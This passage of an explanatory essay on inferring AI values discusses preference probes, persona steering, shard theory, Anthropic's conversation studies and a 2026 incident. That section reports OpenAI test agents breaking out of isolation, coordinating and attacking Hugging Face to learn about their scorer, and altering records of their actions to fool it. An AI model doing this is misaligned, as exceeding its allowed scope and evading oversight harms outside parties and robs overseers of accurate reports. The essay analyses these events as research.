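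However, the direction also tracked whether the model accepted simple facts, such as that "a" comes before "b". Its correlation with a direction found from those facts alone was 0.995. There is no obvious reason alphabetical order would be desirable, so the direction seems to represent agreement at least as much as value. Steering along it also changed the model's arguments. For example, the model defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by writing that "i" comes before "h".

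The preference probe has a similar ambiguity. On Gemma, it gave true claims higher scores than false ones, and a prompt that described a compulsive liar reversed the order. An auditor may therefore mistake a high score for a preference when it reflects the model's judgment that a statement is correct, or the statement's fit with the model's current role.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, also started from something other than choices, in this case stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They used the average activations to find a direction for each emotion, then measured the model's preferences among 64 activities. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated at 0.71 with how much the model preferred an activity, and activation along the "hostile" direction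 correlated at −0.74. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by an average of 212 Elo points, enough to turn an even choice into odds of about 3.4 to one. Steering with "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303.

These directions are a network's concepts of emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues stress that they don't imply that the network feels anything. Their largest dimension of variation runs from negative to positive, which resembles a scale of value, but it accounts for only 26% of the variation between them. Intensity is a second major dimension. One number can therefore summarise much of how these concepts relate to preference, even if the network doesn't store them that way.

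Networks also contain scores that aren't preferences. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) shows that probes can read from reasoning models which possible next tokens are more likely to lead to a correct answer to a maths problem. Such a score measures the chance of success at a given task and doesn't show whether the model would choose that task over another.

### The same network under another persona

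Gilg and colleagues also measured Gemma's preferences under six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with those of the Assistant, their name for the model without a persona prompt.

The researchers then applied the Assistant's probe to harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. When they read Gemma's activations at the end of a response that they had written into the prompt, the probe scored harmless requests higher for the Assistant but harmful requests higher for the evil persona. The gap between the harmful and harmless scores changed from −4.52 to +1.15. At the end of the user's message on Gemma, and at both positions on Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse.

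If two personas have similar tastes, a probe can appear to transfer between them better than it does. Gilg and colleagues therefore checked whether a probe trained on one persona predicted another persona's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did, and it did for all 42 combinations. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about games, where incentives and choices are correlated, so probes for the two will partly align even if the network has no common code for them.

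The Assistant's probe had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, compared with −0.15 for the Assistant's own utilities. But −0.15 is a weak baseline, since reversing the Assistant's ranking would have given +0.15. The probe also accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the persona's utilities. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for the same persona with a probe that read a neighbouring token, so the result may depend on details such as the choice of token.

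The probes generally remained biased towards the persona they were trained on. Among pairs of personas that didn't include the Assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on and 0.43 with those of the persona it was applied to. An early abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the preference representation "largely shared across personas", but the later version claims only that some preference information transfers.

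The steering results are stronger. With the evil persona, steering both tasks moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 6% to 94%. When one task was harmful and the other harmless, steering could make the evil persona pick the harmless one, so the direction doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

Further training can change a persona more deeply than a prompt does. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to behave like a sadist and found almost no transfer between this version and the Assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. But a probe trained on a smaller Llama model transferred to eleven versions that other researchers had trained to have particular characters, though this result uses the best layer for each version. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that directions for traits such as assertiveness also differ between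 prompted personas, and warns that probes may become less reliable away from the default assistant.

Gemma contains a signal that behaves like a score and can control its choices, which is some evidence for a scalar. But what the signal favours depends on the context, so a ranking measured under the default prompt would misrepresent the evil persona's preferences. To predict Gemma's choices in general, an observer needs to know what it prefers in each context.

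### Values as influences on decisions

Some alignment researchers had proposed a similar picture before these experiments. Turner, Quintin Pope and others developed shard theory, in which a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner gives the example of someone who values candy. One part of this value makes the person grab candy when they see it, and another makes them plan to get some when they are hungry and their blood sugar is low. Thousands of such parts could make up the value, and the person would still value candy if they lost a few.

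On this view, a person's candy value is a piece of circuitry that needn't produce a number, so it makes no literal sense to maximise it. The person wants candy, not the strongest possible activation of their candy-detecting circuits, and therefore has no reason to seek out strange situations that trigger those circuits without providing candy.

Shard theory also draws attention to when each value is active, which a ranking of outcomes leaves out. Turner describes a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, he will avoid the house while his kinder values are active. To predict that he will avoid it, an observer has to know which values are active when he decides where to go, as well as how he behaves in the house.

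On the podcast AXRP, Pope adds that values affect which plans come to mind, as well as how people compare them. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. A utility function could rank both outcomes correctly without showing that the person never considered the explosion. An observer would have to include this effect in the decision rule, for example by modelling which options the agent considers.

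There is little direct experimental support for the theory. In 2023, Turner and colleagues studied a small network that earlier researchers had trained to find cheese near the top right corner of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner and colleagues found eleven channels, or groups of activations, that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by editing them. This is evidence of two goals whose influence varies with the situation. But a single reward with one term for cheese and another for the corner, each weighted by distance, might produce similar behaviour.

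Defenders of utility functions can reply more generally that the function's input can include context, so that the value of candy depends on hunger. Such a function can fit any behaviour, as can a reward that depends on the whole history, but so can a long enough list of contextual influences.

The same problem affects *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a more radical proposal that explains human decisions without any scalar rewards or utilities. In this theory, people complete patterns much as a language model does, and their goals depend on their situation and social role. The paper includes a construction meant to show that pattern completion can simulate reward-based theories, and argues that pattern completion is the simpler explanation. If each kind of theory can simulate the other, the test is again how well they predict behaviour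 in new contexts.

The preference probe offers some evidence on this point. In the earlier report, prompts that gave Gemma new likes and dislikes produced utilities that correlated at only 0.11 with the original ones. The original probe, reading activations recorded under the new prompts, predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63. Its weights hadn't changed, so the new context affected its predictions through the activations. The probe thus worked roughly as defenders of utility functions propose, as a single scoring rule whose input includes the context, and it predicted preferences in contexts it wasn't trained on. The sadist version of Qwen shows that such a rule can also fail completely.

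An observer who wants a rule that works across contexts should sample many of them. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on 2,000 tasks from a single persona, its average correlation with the utilities of other personas was 0.49. Dividing the same number of tasks among four personas raised the average correlation to 0.71.

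## Observation of models in use

Ordinary users put language models into far more situations than an experimenter could invent, so records of real use may show how a model's values vary with context. Anthropic has used such records in two studies of the values its Claude models express. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test in July 2026, researchers also used records to investigate the agents' motives.

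### Values in ordinary conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's responses depended more on interpretation than on facts.

"Values in the Wild" defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. A Claude model read each conversation and listed the values in Claude's responses as short labels. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". If Claude suggests using the job to learn new skills, the label might be "professional growth". The model listed users' values only when users had stated them explicitly.

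This produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values, with an average of four per conversation. An algorithm grouped labels with similar meanings into 266 clusters, then into 26 larger ones, and finally into five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. The most common labels were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Three-quarters of the labels each appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

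Many labels appeared more often in some tasks than in others. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics, and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. Huang and colleagues measured each association by how many standard deviations the observed count was above the count expected if value and task were unrelated. The result for historical accuracy and controversial events was 24.55, and anything above 4.33 counted as significant.

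A high figure is strong evidence that a value and a task are associated, but the association may still be weak. Suppose each occurs in 3,000 of 300,000 conversations. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in about 30 conversations, with a standard deviation of 5.4. A figure of 24.55 would mean 24.55 standard deviations above that, or about 163 conversations, so the value would still be missing from about 95% of the conversations about that task.

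Claude's values also varied with the user's. When users valued authenticity, Claude often expressed authenticity too, but it tended to respond to deception with honesty and harm prevention. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of all conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. The rest contained no user values. Strong resistance was most typical when users wanted harmful or explicit content, and reframing in conversations about mental health and relationships.

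These percentages depend on the labeling prompt. The researchers found user values in 64.3% of conversations with the prompt that classified Claude's reactions, but in only 45.1% with the prompt that listed explicitly stated values. The method also doesn't record who expressed a value first, so a match doesn't prove that Claude was following the user.

### What frequencies leave out

A single ranking of Claude's values would hide most of this variation between tasks. A ranking by overall frequency would put historical accuracy far below professionalism, although historical accuracy may matter more in an answer about a disputed massacre. A taxonomy with separate statistics for each task keeps the variation, and an observer could use it to predict which considerations Claude will raise when giving relationship advice.

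How often a value appears doesn't show how much weight it has. Suppose one user in a thousand asks an assistant for help with a weapon, and the assistant always refuses. Harm prevention might then appear in about 0.1% of conversations and helpfulness in a quarter of them, although harm prevention takes priority whenever the two conflict. To estimate a trade-off rate, an observer would need conversations in which the values conflict to different degrees. Cases of resistance come closest, but they show only which value took priority, not how small the harm would have to be for Claude to help.

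Huang and colleagues cite revealed preference theory to support their method. Economists who use this theory know both what a person chose and what else the person could have chosen. A conversation contains only the response Claude gave, so the observer has to imagine the alternatives. Forced-choice experiments provide the alternatives but are less realistic.

There is also little evidence that the expressed values guide Claude's responses. Human reviewers found that the labels accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time, but an accurate description of a response may not identify its cause. Transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness varied least between tasks, and Huang and colleagues suggest that such stable values may guide Claude's behaviour much as values are thought to guide people. But these labels may instead fit almost any competent answer. If so, they would explain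 Claude's behaviour no better than we would explain a bottle cap's behaviour by saying that it is rewarded for whatever it does.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations alone can't fully determine a model's underlying values, and that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own responses. Their method still helped them find faults, because rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" led them to conversations in which users may have got around Claude's safeguards.

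### Comparing models and languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, applied a revised method to 309,815 conversations, split equally across three models and 20 languages. The researchers merged the original labels into 339 broader values and had Claude mark each as present or absent in every conversation. They looked for values that tended to occur together and summarised the patterns with four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution.

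The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. If the 339 values were unrelated and equally variable, any four axes would capture only about 1%, so the patterns are real. But the four axes leave out most of the variation, and a single number would leave out even more. Some of the remaining variation may come from labeling errors, so the study doesn't show how many dimensions a complete description would need.

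These comparisons control for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, unlike the associations in the 2025 study. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If positions on this axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation will be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time. A model's average position is therefore a weak predictor of where any one conversation falls.

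Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. The controls can't rule out every other explanation, because users who write in different languages or choose different models may also differ in tone and style. An experimenter could remove most of these differences by translating one request into both languages and sending it to every model.

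### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks. To pass, an agent had to obtain a secret code by exploiting a specified weakness in a program, but many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

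The agents were looking for private data about tests like theirs, perhaps to find answers to their tasks or to learn how the scorer, the program that graded them, worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

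The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes, so they had little reason to steal them. But these records showed that they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. As far as METR could tell, the scorer did not check this, and submitting the code would have been enough.

An observer who saw only the attack, and assumed that the agents understood the scoring, would conclude that they wanted something other than a passing score. Once the observer knows about their false belief about the scoring, the attack makes sense as an attempt to pass. The same problem arose with the medical AI whose choice of treatment depended on its world model, but these agents had written down their beliefs.

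METR also had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or access to other systems | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
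| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have given both of the first two reasons, so the dispute is about which mattered more. In the classification, the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30%. METR says the two were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's record for what it revealed about the scorer. METR also didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

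The 100 agents aren't 100 independent pieces of evidence, because they had access to the same messages and some may have taken their reasons from one another. OpenAI also chose most of the transcripts it gave METR by searching for agents that had used the message board, so the figures don't measure how often the same models would behave this way in general.

### What the agents' writing adds

An agent's actions don't show which options it considered and rejected, but its writing can. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate someone outside the test, and the first agent dropped it. Someone who saw only that no email was sent could not have known whether the agents had rejected the idea or never had it. Such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their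 task, and most continued anyway.

The writing also gives some information about trade-offs. Several agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. Some of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they may have believed they were giving up very little, which would make them less generous than their actions alone suggest. One agent abandoned a risky experiment after judging that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and had perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own task. Another explanation for the cooperation, which METR did not investigate, is that OpenAI had trained the agents to work with others in certain cases.

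Written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why a model acts. In the multiple-choice experiments, some models worked out the right answer and then picked option A anyway. The agents in this incident had also tried to alter records of their actions to fool the scorer, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts. But METR found no evidence that the agents had manipulated their reasoning, which they seemed to assume the scorer would not read. This makes the reasoning more credible than an explanation written for a judge.

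METR also relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that these readers had misled it. The conclusion about the scorer is therefore plausible but tentative. The evidence that agents were interested in the scorer is much stronger than the evidence for the estimate of how many were mainly motivated by it.

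### Alternatives that nobody chose

Observation can reveal options that an experimenter wouldn't think to include. A forced-choice experiment, for example, would probably never have offered an agent the option of joining hundreds of others in an attack. Observation also shows what a model does when it has days to act and other agents to talk to. But the observer can't choose the options or the environment, so can't set up a situation in which two explanations predict different behaviour.

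The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations after such incidents to cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training caused the misbehaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of this investigation. METR also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the attackers, which OpenAI had deactivated.

With access to that model, an experimenter could repeat the test in an isolated copy of the environment and give the agents a complete and credible description of the scorer. Agents that only wanted to learn how the scorer worked would no longer have a reason to attack, but agents looking for solutions still would.
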